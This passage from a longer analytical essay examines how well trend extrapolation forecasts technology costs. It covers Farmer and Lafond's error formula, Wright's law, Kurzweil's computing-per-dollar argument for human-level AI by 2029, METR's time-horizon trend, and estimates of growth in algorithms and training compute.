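where y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. The typical size of a shock is K. If costs scatter around a fixed line, a bad year has no effect on later ones. In a random walk its effect is permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest cost and adds μ for each year ahead.

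Suppose that an analyst estimates μ and K from the last m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead. The expected value of (error/K)² is then

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The first τ comes from future shocks, which add up. The τ²/m comes from the error in estimating μ, which is repeated in every year of the forecast. The fraction in front allows for the error in estimating K. If a chemical has K = 0.05, its price typically deviates from its trend by 5 percent in a year. A 20-year forecast based on five yearly changes will typically be off by a factor of 2. With 16 changes, it will typically be off by a factor of about 1.4.

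To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond started with cost records for 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. For the remaining 53, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead from every possible past year, using only the five yearly changes before it. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

The errors grew with the forecasting horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because shocks in neighboring years tend to go in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond added a term for this and chose its strength to match the errors, so part of the agreement comes from that fitting. It is still impressive that one added number made the formula fit at almost every horizon from 1 to 20 years and also gave the right spread of errors. Beyond about 11 years there was some evidence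 of bias, with costs falling more slowly than forecast.

This is probably the best evidence that trend forecasts of technology work. It also gives forecasters realistic error bars. Solar panel prices had been falling by about 10 percent a year, but Farmer and Lafond still estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that the price in 2030 would be at least as high as in 2013.

The selection of technologies makes the method look slightly better than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each complete record to decide whether a technology was improving, which a forecaster partway through the record could not have done. A product whose cost fell for ten years and then rose back would probably have been excluded from the test. They found that removing half the technologies at random made little difference, but that doesn't address this problem, because the missing technologies were not excluded at random.

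### Single products and composites

Almost all of the 53 records describe single products, and 39 of them are chemicals or metals. One record covers polyester fiber, the last of the tire-cord materials, whose cost fell by about 12 percent a year, but no record covers the whole sequence from cotton to polyester. Producers may have changed their processes during the periods some records cover, and Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that several records contain clear breaks in trend. They argue that such breaks are too small and too rare to ruin the forecasts overall. They didn't separately test forecasts that span a change of mechanism.

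Genome sequencing is the clearest composite in the set and the most volatile technology. But it has only 13 yearly figures, so it supplies 28 of the 8,212 possible forecasts across all horizons, while American milk, with 79 yearly figures, supplies 2,701. Farmer and Lafond found similar results when they weighted each technology equally. A method could fail at every transition in the set and still do well on average.

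The same method, applied to the genome record as of October 2007, gives K = 0.18 from the six yearly changes since 2001. With the allowance for correlated shocks, the 95 percent range for the cost per genome in October 2012 is about $140,000 to $5.2 million. The actual cost was about one twentieth of the lower limit. If the model were right, an error this large would occur about once in a thousand forecasts.

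By 2022 the actual cost was back inside the range, but only because the range had become enormous, from about $190 to $1.1 million.

The problem is how the volatility, K, is estimated. Farmer and Lafond's estimate for sequencing, which includes the years after the transition, is 0.83, more than four times the value from the Sanger years. Volatility measured within a segment reflects only how much costs vary while the mechanism stays the same, so a forecast can look precise and be badly wrong at a transition. Pooling many technologies helps only if the pool contains enough transitions, and their pool contains mostly records of products such as benzene and beer.

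Farmer and Lafond note that studies of computing over long periods find accelerating progress. They suggest that constant exponential improvement may therefore be a reasonable approximation only over about 50 years or less, which would limit how far their results extend.

### Forecasting from production instead of time

Analysts can also forecast costs with Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of airplanes and holds that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A 2013 comparison of several forecasting formulas by Béla Nagy and others used nearly the same set of technologies as Farmer and Lafond. Its main result, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), was that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Moore's law here means any constant exponential decline in cost over time.

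Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, explain why the two are so close. For most products, cumulative production itself grows exponentially. If it doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost also falls by about 10.6 percent every year, and nobody can tell the two laws apart. Lafond and colleagues derived an error formula for Wright's law and tested it on 51 products. The term τ²/m becomes

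(total future growth)² / (sum of squared past yearly growth),

where growth means the yearly change in the logarithm of cumulative production. With steady growth g, this is (gτ)²/(mg²), which is τ²/m again.

Lafond and colleagues found that their error formula worked reasonably well. They tested it assuming that the forecaster knows future production. That assumption suits a government deciding how many solar panels to subsidize, but a forecaster who needs a date must also predict production.

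Wright's law gave a better forecast than the time trend across the transition in sequencing technology, but its forecast was still far too high. NHGRI's centers reported having sequenced about 16,200 million bases by September 2001 and 563,000 million by October 2007. Over the same period, the cost of a million bases fell from $5,292 to $397, or by about 40 percent per doubling of the total. By October 2012 the total had risen another 1,400-fold. If an analyst in 2007 had known about this increase, Wright's law would have given a cost of about $2.00 per million bases. The actual cost was about 7 cents, so the forecast was 27 times too high, compared with more than 600 times for the time trend.

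That is a large improvement, but much of it comes from knowing how production would grow. The centers sequenced so much more after 2007 largely because the new machines had made sequencing cheap, so the production figures already reflect the transition. The result also depends on when the count begins. The centers' count seems to start in 2001, although they had been sequencing for years. Adding 20,000 million bases for earlier work would lower the forecast for 2012 to about 48 cents, only 7 times too high. An analyst could also restart the count with the new machines, because experience with Sanger chemistry was of little use with them, but that would leave no earlier record to extrapolate.

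Trend extrapolation is common, but there is little research on it. Tsai and colleagues searched for work published from 1990 to 2022 and found 25 relevant studies among 5,498 results.

### Composite series for information technology

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) studied trends that deliberately combine successive technologies. Their data cover information storage, transmission and processing, with one series for performance and another for performance per dollar in each category. The storage series run from punch cards through magnetic tape and magnetic disks to optical disks. The transmission series run from single cables through coaxial cables to optical ones. The processing series run from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits, much as on the charts of Moravec and Kurzweil. Five of the six series go back to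 the nineteenth century.

Each series is an envelope, because Nagy and colleagues kept only the devices that set a new record. They fitted the curve

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

where y is performance, t is time, and α, β and λ are adjustable numbers. This curve is a solution of the growth equation dP/dt = k × P^a, with a = 1 − λ. A λ of zero gives an exponential, and a negative λ gives a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

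λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so progress had accelerated and a constant exponential didn't fit. The estimated dates when performance would become infinite were too uncertain to be useful, and Nagy and colleagues point out that infinite performance is physically impossible.

They also tried two other accelerating curves, Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a break. On the Bayesian information criterion, the broken exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. The differences were too small to establish which curve was best, even though their extrapolations diverge widely.

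Nagy and colleagues expected the broken exponential to forecast poorly, because a forecaster who accepts one break has no reason to rule out another. That is a fair objection to forecasting with the curve, but it doesn't make a past break less likely.

An appendix offers a possible reason for the shape of the curve. If each innovation has many requirements and is complete only when the last one is met, then with some further assumptions about cost, performance follows the fitted formula. But λ can be negative, zero or positive, so the argument is compatible with accelerating, exponential or slowing progress, and only the data favor acceleration.

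All of these results concern how well curves fit the past, and Nagy and colleagues warn that such fits are unreliable as forecasts. They didn't run hindcasts on the six series or forecast across any of the transitions. The small-arms hindcasts from 1800 and 1900 don't test a forecast across a transition either, because gunpowder supplied the energy before and after both dates.

The six series could support a direct test. An analyst could cut off the storage record just before magnetic tape, forecast the next few decades and compare the errors with those of forecasts that stay within one technology. The series contain eight transitions: three in storage, two in transmission and three in processing. The performance and cost series for each task share the same transitions, so using both would not double the evidence. The analyst would also have to choose the cutoff dates and curves before seeing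 which ones worked.

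## From computing per dollar to a date for human-level AI

Kurzweil used his chart of computing per dollar to predict when machines would match human intelligence. In 1999 he wrote that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he kept that date in his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*. In the test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges can't tell which is which. Other experts had expected to wait about a century for such a machine. When Science Friday asked Kurzweil why he had got it right and they hadn't, he credited his chart.

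A price trend doesn't give a date for AI without some further assumptions. With the figures from *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's earlier book *The Singularity Is Near*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Computing per dollar keeps growing along the composite trend.
2. A human brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second.
3. So around 2023, $1,000 buys as much computing as a brain does.
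4. Researchers find the software that makes such a machine intelligent.
5. Human-level AI arrives by 2029.

Of the claims on this list, the trend supports only the one about future prices. The estimate of the brain's computing power has to come from neuroscience, and the 2023 date follows from these two by arithmetic. The claim about software and the six-year gap between affordable hardware and human-level AI each need separate evidence. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil gave both 2020 and 2023 as the date when $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, so the gap could equally be nine years.

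### How much the brain estimate matters

In 2001 Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The 2005 figure of 10^16 is for a machine that reproduces what each region of the brain does. Kurzweil thought a computer would need about 10^19 calculations per second, a thousand times the 2005 figure, to simulate the important details of every neuron and connection.

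A factor of 1,000 is almost exactly ten doublings. If the brain estimate is wrong by that much, the hardware date moves by 10 years when computing per dollar doubles every year, and by 20 years when it doubles every two years. The table starts from 10^16 in 2023 and also shows the dates on Kurzweil's accelerating curve.

| Calculations per second in a brain | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years | Kurzweil's curve |
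|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^14 | 2016 | 2010 | 2017 |
| 10^16 | 2023 | 2023 | 2023 |
| 10^19 | 2033 | 2043 | 2032 |

Kurzweil argued that even very large errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power would shift the date by relatively few years. That is true as long as the trend stays steep, and it is the best feature of the argument, because a rough estimate is enough to get a date within a decade or so.

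But other people have used the same approach to reach very different conclusions. Dettmers (2015) compared neurons with the artificial neural networks used to recognize images, estimated the brain's computing power and concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. (The singularity is a period of runaway technological change, which Kurzweil expects around 2045.)

### Did $1,000 buy a brain in 2023?

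If a brain needs 10^16 calculations per second, $1,000 apparently did not buy that much computing in 2023. Kurzweil's curve implies that computing per dollar would grow about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, but in the 2024 book he reports growth of about 11,200-fold since 2005, after inflation, with a doubling every 16 months. If his curve was right about 2005, $1,000 bought about 5 × 10^14 calculations per second in 2023, roughly a twentieth of his forecast. At the slower rate, it would buy 10^16 in about 2029, which leaves no time to develop the software.

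In the 2024 book, Kurzweil nevertheless says that events have "kept on schedule". This may be partly because he lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blog review of the book, he now puts it at 10^14 calculations per second, a hundredth of his earlier figure. By that estimate, $1,000 first bought as much computing power as a brain around 2020. The slower hardware had made the date about six years later, and the lower brain estimate made it about nine years earlier.

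The predicted date of human-level AI stayed at 2029 when the hardware fell behind and when the brain estimate dropped a hundredfold, so it seems to depend little on either. There may be good scientific reasons for the lower estimate. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* praises many of Kurzweil's long-range claims about computing power as very accurate, which is too generous to this one.

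The forecast's record so far also doesn't show whether the trend can survive another transition. In 2001 Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. But the processors behind recent AI are still integrated circuits that do their calculations on flat silicon, so the impressive growth since 2005 has all come from one mechanism. According to the blog review, the last two points on the 2024 chart are Google's specialized AI chips, which customers can rent but not buy.

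### Is more computing enough?

Lanier thought software was the weak point. In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, he complained that programmers didn't seem to write much better software as computers got much faster. His laptop in 2000 took all night to index its files, though a far slower laptop had taken about an hour ten years earlier.

This is partly because the work often grows faster than the data. If a program compares every file with every other file, ten times as many files require about 100 times as many comparisons, which uses up a hundredfold gain in speed. Large programs also become brittle, because old code written for different purposes has to work together. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems without new ideas that nobody could foresee. He also doubted that a neural network would become intelligent just because Moore's law let it grow huge.

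The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar objection in 2010. He thought that finding the right algorithms was the main obstacle to AI, so hardware trends were a poor guide to when it would arrive.

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) agreed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. He replied that software was also improving exponentially, with programmers' productivity doubling about every six years. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech-recognition program that knew 1,000 words, while in 2001 a $50 program knew 100,000. At that rate of doubling, programmers would be about 25 times as productive in 2029 as in 2001. Nobody could say whether human-level AI needed a 25-fold improvement or a million-fold one, or whether productivity was the right measure.

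Kurzweil's main answer was that researchers could copy the brain. As an example he cited Lloyd Watts, who had built software models of more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. With these models, Watts's speech-recognition system could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil thought it conservative to expect detailed models of the whole brain within thirty years, or by 2031, which is two years after his date for human-level AI.

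Kurzweil gives a better reply in his 2024 book. In 1964 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt showed him the Perceptron, a single-layer neural network that recognized printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt expected that more layers would fix this, but hadn't tried it. Networks with many layers remained impractical for decades because they needed too much computing power and data. Kurzweil estimates that computing per dollar grew 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016, and says this growth made Rosenblatt's idea work.

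If that is right, hardware and software are less separate than Lanier assumed. A neural network learns from examples what no programmer knows how to write down, and cheaper computing lets it learn from more examples. Lanier's doubts about very large networks look much weaker now than they did in 2000.

Cheap computing also helped expert systems, which follow rules that people write by hand. But Kurzweil explains that these systems hit a "complexity ceiling", because each new rule can interact badly with the existing ones. Ten rules can combine in 1,023 ways. A forecaster in 1985 could not have predicted from the price of computing alone that neural networks would succeed and expert systems would stall. Kurzweil also credits better algorithms and much larger collections of data, neither of which appears on the chart.

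### Does recent AI vindicate the chart?

By late 2026, the prediction of human-level AI by 2029 had become quite plausible. The Decoder reported in May that an OpenAI model had disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In November, Anthropic published results for its model Claude Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects. The model's work was at least as good as a human professional's on 41.3 percent of them. But that month the research group Epoch AI also tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard for Epoch AI's employees on any task.

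Whether Kurzweil is right will depend partly on the test. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, under rules that Kurzweil considers much harder than those of other versions. He also told Science Friday that by 2029 a computer would be able to do anything a human can do, a much stronger claim than that it could pass for human in a text conversation.

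Even if Kurzweil is right about the date, AI developers have not used $1,000 machines to get this far. One of his examples from 2023 is a Google cloud system that performs 2.6 × 10^19 operations per second. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 10^15, so the system needs about 26,000 of these chips, each costing far more than $1,000.

Developers need such clusters mainly for training, when a network learns from data. Open Philanthropy separates the hardware needed to train a system from the hardware needed to run it, and notes that brain estimates therefore play a different role in its work than in Kurzweil's forecasts. Training needs far more hardware. Suppose that training a model takes 10^25 operations, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. A $1,000 machine with the power of a brain, at 10^16 operations per second, would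 need 32 years. The Google system could do it in under five days at full speed.

The choice of $1,000 looks arbitrary. A laboratory with $1 million can buy 1,000 times as much computing, so it reaches any given level ten years earlier if prices halve every year. With $1 billion it gets there twenty years earlier. Kurzweil knew this, and in 2001 he expected supercomputers to match a brain by 2010. It is therefore unclear why human-level AI should arrive only when that much computing costs $1,000. One possible reason is that cheap machines let many more people experiment, but the chart provides no evidence that research works this way.

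The method also differed from the route Kurzweil considered most compelling, which was copying the brain. Large language models learn mostly by predicting text, and their developers didn't need a detailed model of the brain. Kurzweil deserves some credit, because the 2001 essay also described training huge neural networks and having computers read all the world's literature. He expected computers to read and understand documents on their own by the 2010s. His date didn't depend on either method in particular.

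### What a correct date would confirm

The progress of AI is strong evidence against the view that human-level AI would take centuries. Some experts who looked closely at a single problem also underestimated progress. Kurzweil gives the example of Tomaso Poggio, an AI researcher at MIT, who said in October 2014 that describing the content of an image would require another cycle of basic research. Poggio thought this ability was at least twenty years away, but the next month Google showed a system that had it.

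The evidence against more moderate forecasts is weaker. A 2018 survey of AI experts gave an aggregate date of about 2060 for human-level AI. That now looks late, but a forecaster with a median of 2060 could reasonably have given a 15 percent chance to 2029. Dettmers's claim that there would be no singularity this century could still be right, since human-level AI might not cause one. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubted Kurzweil's steady progress mainly because human stupidity and greed might derail civilization, a worry that better AI doesn't resolve.

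It is also possible to rule out the slow forecasts without confirming Kurzweil's argument. Suppose that in 2000 someone considered three explanations equally likely:

- Human-level AI arrives soon after $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain.
- It arrives when companies spend enough on very large neural networks.
- It requires a century of new ideas.

Suppose also that the $1,000-brain and heavy-spending explanations each gave a 50 percent chance of AI as capable as today's by 2026, while the century of new ideas gave 5 percent. After seeing today's AI, the person should raise the first two explanations from 33 to 48 percent each and lower the century of new ideas to 5 percent. Today's AI is strong evidence against the century of new ideas, but it doesn't help the person choose between the other two explanations. The huge clusters are evidence for heavy spending over the $1,000 brain.

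A date can be right even if the assumptions behind it are wrong, as with Stine's story about Sputnik. Human-level AI could arrive in 2029 with hardware that improved more slowly than forecast, budgets that grew much larger, and software that was developed in a different way.

Fisher and Severini offer a reason these disputes last so long. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is only likely. Weak skeptics make long-range forecasts with different curves, and strong skeptics distrust such forecasts altogether. Fisher and Severini argue that the two sides mostly disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology and be recognized there, what time spans are suitable for predictions, and whether technological growth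 will speed up, hold steady or stagnate. They think science can't prove an answer to any of these questions.

One of Fisher and Severini's examples is the long argument between Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose early research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's 2005 book. Modis fits S-curves to trends that Kurzweil considers exponential. Kurzweil replies that they only disagree about when the curves will level off. Fitting S-curves can also produce wrong forecasts. In 2005 Modis fitted one to internet adoption and predicted it would level off at around 72 percent, but about 92 percent of Americans were online by the time Fisher and Severini wrote.

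They are right that people often choose a curve because of what they already believe about history, but I think they go too far in treating the underlying questions as ones that evidence can't answer. Anyone can check what computing cost in 2023, or whether a machine can do a particular job. Such results have already changed minds. According to Kurzweil, the consensus date for human-level AI on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from the 2040s or 2050s to 2029 by May 2022, after surprising progress in AI.

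Agreement among forecasters does not independently support the chart, however. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's argument and relied on surveys of experts instead, but Fisher and Severini suspect that many respondents had absorbed the same ideas about accelerating technology. About 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators ran. Belief in the trend can also help make it come true, because companies and governments that think human-level AI is inevitable have a strong incentive to build it first, and their spending brings the date forward.

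### The chart as a guide to timing

The best argument for the chart is that AI researchers needed far more computing than they had in 1999, and Kurzweil took seriously how quickly it would become affordable. If computing per dollar doubles every 16 months, computing becomes about 180 times cheaper in a decade. Kurzweil reports that corporate investment in AI rose 13-fold in the decade to 2022, to $189 billion. If spending on computing rose in proportion, falling prices accounted for about two thirds of the doublings in total computing. The share was smaller for the largest AI systems, because their budgets grew much faster than total investment.

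A forecaster who ignored the price of computing would have missed one of the main reasons neural networks became practical. Kurzweil's chart probably helped him forecast better than people who judged AI by what it could do in 1999. It was most useful for estimating when a known method would become affordable, which is also how he used such trends as an inventor.

The blog reviewer once extrapolated computing per dollar too. As a graduate student around 1980, he estimated that simulating two billion years of continental drift would take at least ten years on the best computers available. He proposed spending ten years writing good software while waiting for an affordable machine 100 times as fast. Kurzweil's chart shows flat progress from 1978 to 1988, and the reviewer reckons it took another five or six years to catch up.

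## AI capability trends across changes of method

Kurzweil's chart measures the computing that developers can buy. The best-known measure of what their AI systems can do with it is the time horizon, introduced in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It rose from about two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to about a working week for leading models in late 2026. Developers changed their methods several times in those years, so the trend looks composite.

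### How METR measures a time horizon

For the original version, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, combined three sets of tasks. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems, HCAST covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and 66 new tasks cover shorter work. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

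p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If h is two hours and β is 0.86, the model has an 80 percent chance on a 24-minute task and a 20 percent chance on a 10-hour one.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and the even chance of success applies across tasks of that length, not to each one. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, in that a program can score them. The people METR timed had no background in the project, so an employee who knew the code would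 often be faster.

In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) released version 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

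When METR changed the tasks it used, its estimate of the trend changed too. Since 2023, the horizon had doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones. Over ten years, forecasts based on those two rates would differ by a factor of more than 50. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, but considers them an improvement overall.

By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times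 for the new tasks are estimates.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with different treatments of the human times. The doubling time changed by at most 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) also found that, for recent models, fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raises the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent.

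Equal steps on the chart also aren't equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On version 1.1, GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour, so some of the progress between them may come from this easier range.

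### Methods that build on one another

GPT-2 and GPT-3 came from pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict text. OpenAI made GPT-3 better than GPT-2 mainly by using a larger network and more data. Around 2022, developers added training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. From late 2024, OpenAI's o1 and later models were trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and learned to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. By 2026, developers were also running teams of agents, in which several models use tools and divide up a job.

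Each of these methods builds on the earlier ones, whereas nylon is not made from rayon. A reasoning model is still a pretrained network, and a team of agents usually consists of reasoning models. The AI trend is therefore composite in a weaker sense than the tire cord trend. Progress can come from several methods at once, and a limit on pretraining could slow all of them.

This also makes the transitions hard to count. GPT-4 was larger than earlier models, and OpenAI had also trained it on human feedback, so nobody can attribute its longer time horizon to either change alone. Teams of agents have contributed little to the trend so far, because METR's published procedure tests a single model with software that gives it tools. That leaves two transitions, human feedback and reasoning, as evidence about the next one.

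The change to reasoning models seems to have steepened the trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Developers had scaled up reinforcement learning enormously by then, but there had been no very large jump.

*METR Time Horizons* also credits reinforcement learning with the faster pace, and gives a reason to expect that pace to end. A company that uses 1 percent of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold by shifting half of its training compute to it, but only once. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training compute. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown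 had not appeared by November 2026.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) also forecasts a slowdown. It models pretraining and reasoning as successive S-curves and multiplies them. If n components each grow exponentially at rate g, their product grows at rate n × g. The rate falls by g each time a component levels off, and growth stops when the last one does.

This fits how the methods build on one another better than if each replaced the last. But the projected plateau follows from allowing only two components. People who extend the exponential assume instead that new components will arrive in time, usually without knowing what they will be. The plateau hasn't come so far. The best base model in the paper's projections was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon METR had estimated at just under three hours. A year later, the leading models had horizons of about a work week,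 roughly 14 times as long, although METR measured them on different tasks.

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) counted active ideas in computer science over 36 years and found S-curves in research rather than in capability. The number of ideas rose toward a ceiling after each of three breakthroughs: the image-recognition network AlexNet, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and large language models. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling, but the later cycles approached their ceilings sooner and then declined more sharply. The latest cycle started in 2022, so the evidence for it is thin. A shrinking number of ideas needn't mean slower progress, because researchers may have settled on the ideas that work.

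### Joining benchmarks on one scale

A trend can also combine different measures. AI models soon score close to 100 percent on any fixed benchmark, which then can't distinguish a good model from a better one. According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining results from 41 benchmarks, so that researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same one.

The index uses item response theory, which comes from educational testing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach. In its basic form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

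score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. Suppose that α is 0.2 for two benchmarks, and one model scores 95 percent on the first and 10 percent on the second. The second benchmark is then about 26 points harder. A later model that scores 50 percent on the second is 11 points more capable than the earlier model, even if nobody gives it the first benchmark.

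A trend line can join different measures, different mechanisms, or both. If a company only enlarged its pretrained networks while testers kept switching to harder benchmarks, the index would join many measures of one mechanism. The early computing charts joined both, since the machines and the ways of rating them changed. A steady line on the index could mean that progress was steady across changes of method, but it could also come partly from how the benchmarks were linked.

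In *General capability* (2026), Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, in the way that one degree Celsius is always the same amount of heating. Progress looks linear on an index that rises by 15 points a year, but e^(index/15) ranks every model in the same order and grows exponentially. As with the exponents in the small-arms measure, the data don't determine which version shows the true amount of progress. Forecasters can still predict the index or the score on a future test.

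A high score on the index also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job. The six models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees included the two at the top of the index, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### When the new method suits the test

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as it can for all of METR's original tasks. So the latest change of method helped most on the kind of work the chart measures, and the horizon may have risen faster since 2024 than AI's general usefulness.

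METR's November update included work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. However, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

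Companies' own records suggest a bigger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on the work that employees of OpenAI and Google give their models. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one.

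Some of this gap may arise because employees assign impossible tasks, an objection Naam considers, and they probably try harder tasks as models improve. METR's follow-up work found similar exponential trends in other fields, with very different horizons. But if growth on real work is also slower, a forecaster can't convert METR's horizons to real work just by dividing by 33.

### A few large steps in algorithms

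Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. *GATE* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance halves about every eight months. This figure suggests a steady stream of small improvements.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked for the algorithmic improvements behind a gain that an earlier estimate had put at about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution. Together, these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from the literature still left the total under 100-fold.

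Most of the missing gain came from innovations that help more at larger scale. When the researchers allowed for scale, they could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from one such innovation, the switch from LSTMs (older networks that read text one word at a time) to transformers.

The gain from a new method can grow with scale. If the old method needs T^1.2 units of compute to match what the new one does with T units, the gain is a factor of T^0.2. That factor is 1,000 at 10^15 units and 10,000 at 10^20 units, so measured algorithmic progress rises tenfold between the two scales without any further invention. An apparently smooth trend in algorithms can therefore be the result of one invention combined with a smooth trend in computing.

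*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this dependence,

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until developers have more compute. In that case, even a huge improvement in algorithms from AI researchers would have to wait for more chips. The paper also offers a less restrictive explanation. Perhaps researchers found algorithms that suit large scale because companies were scaling up, and would have found others if compute had been fixed.

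### Three growth rates for training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Estimates of its growth have varied with the models and dates analysts chose. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to the Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) found that the training compute of more than 100 notable models going back to the 1950s doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterward. In a separate group of unusually large models that began in late 2015, compute doubled only about every 10 months. For the largest models between 2010 and 2024, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a doubling time of 5 to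 6 months, which agrees with Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of four- to fivefold growth a year.

| Estimate | Models and dates | Doubling time | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | Largest runs, 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 200,000-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Notable models, 2010–2022 | 6 months | 1,000-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Unusually large models, 2015–2022 | 10 months | 64-fold |
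| *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* | Frontier models, 2010–2024 | 5–6 months | 1,000- to 4,000-fold |

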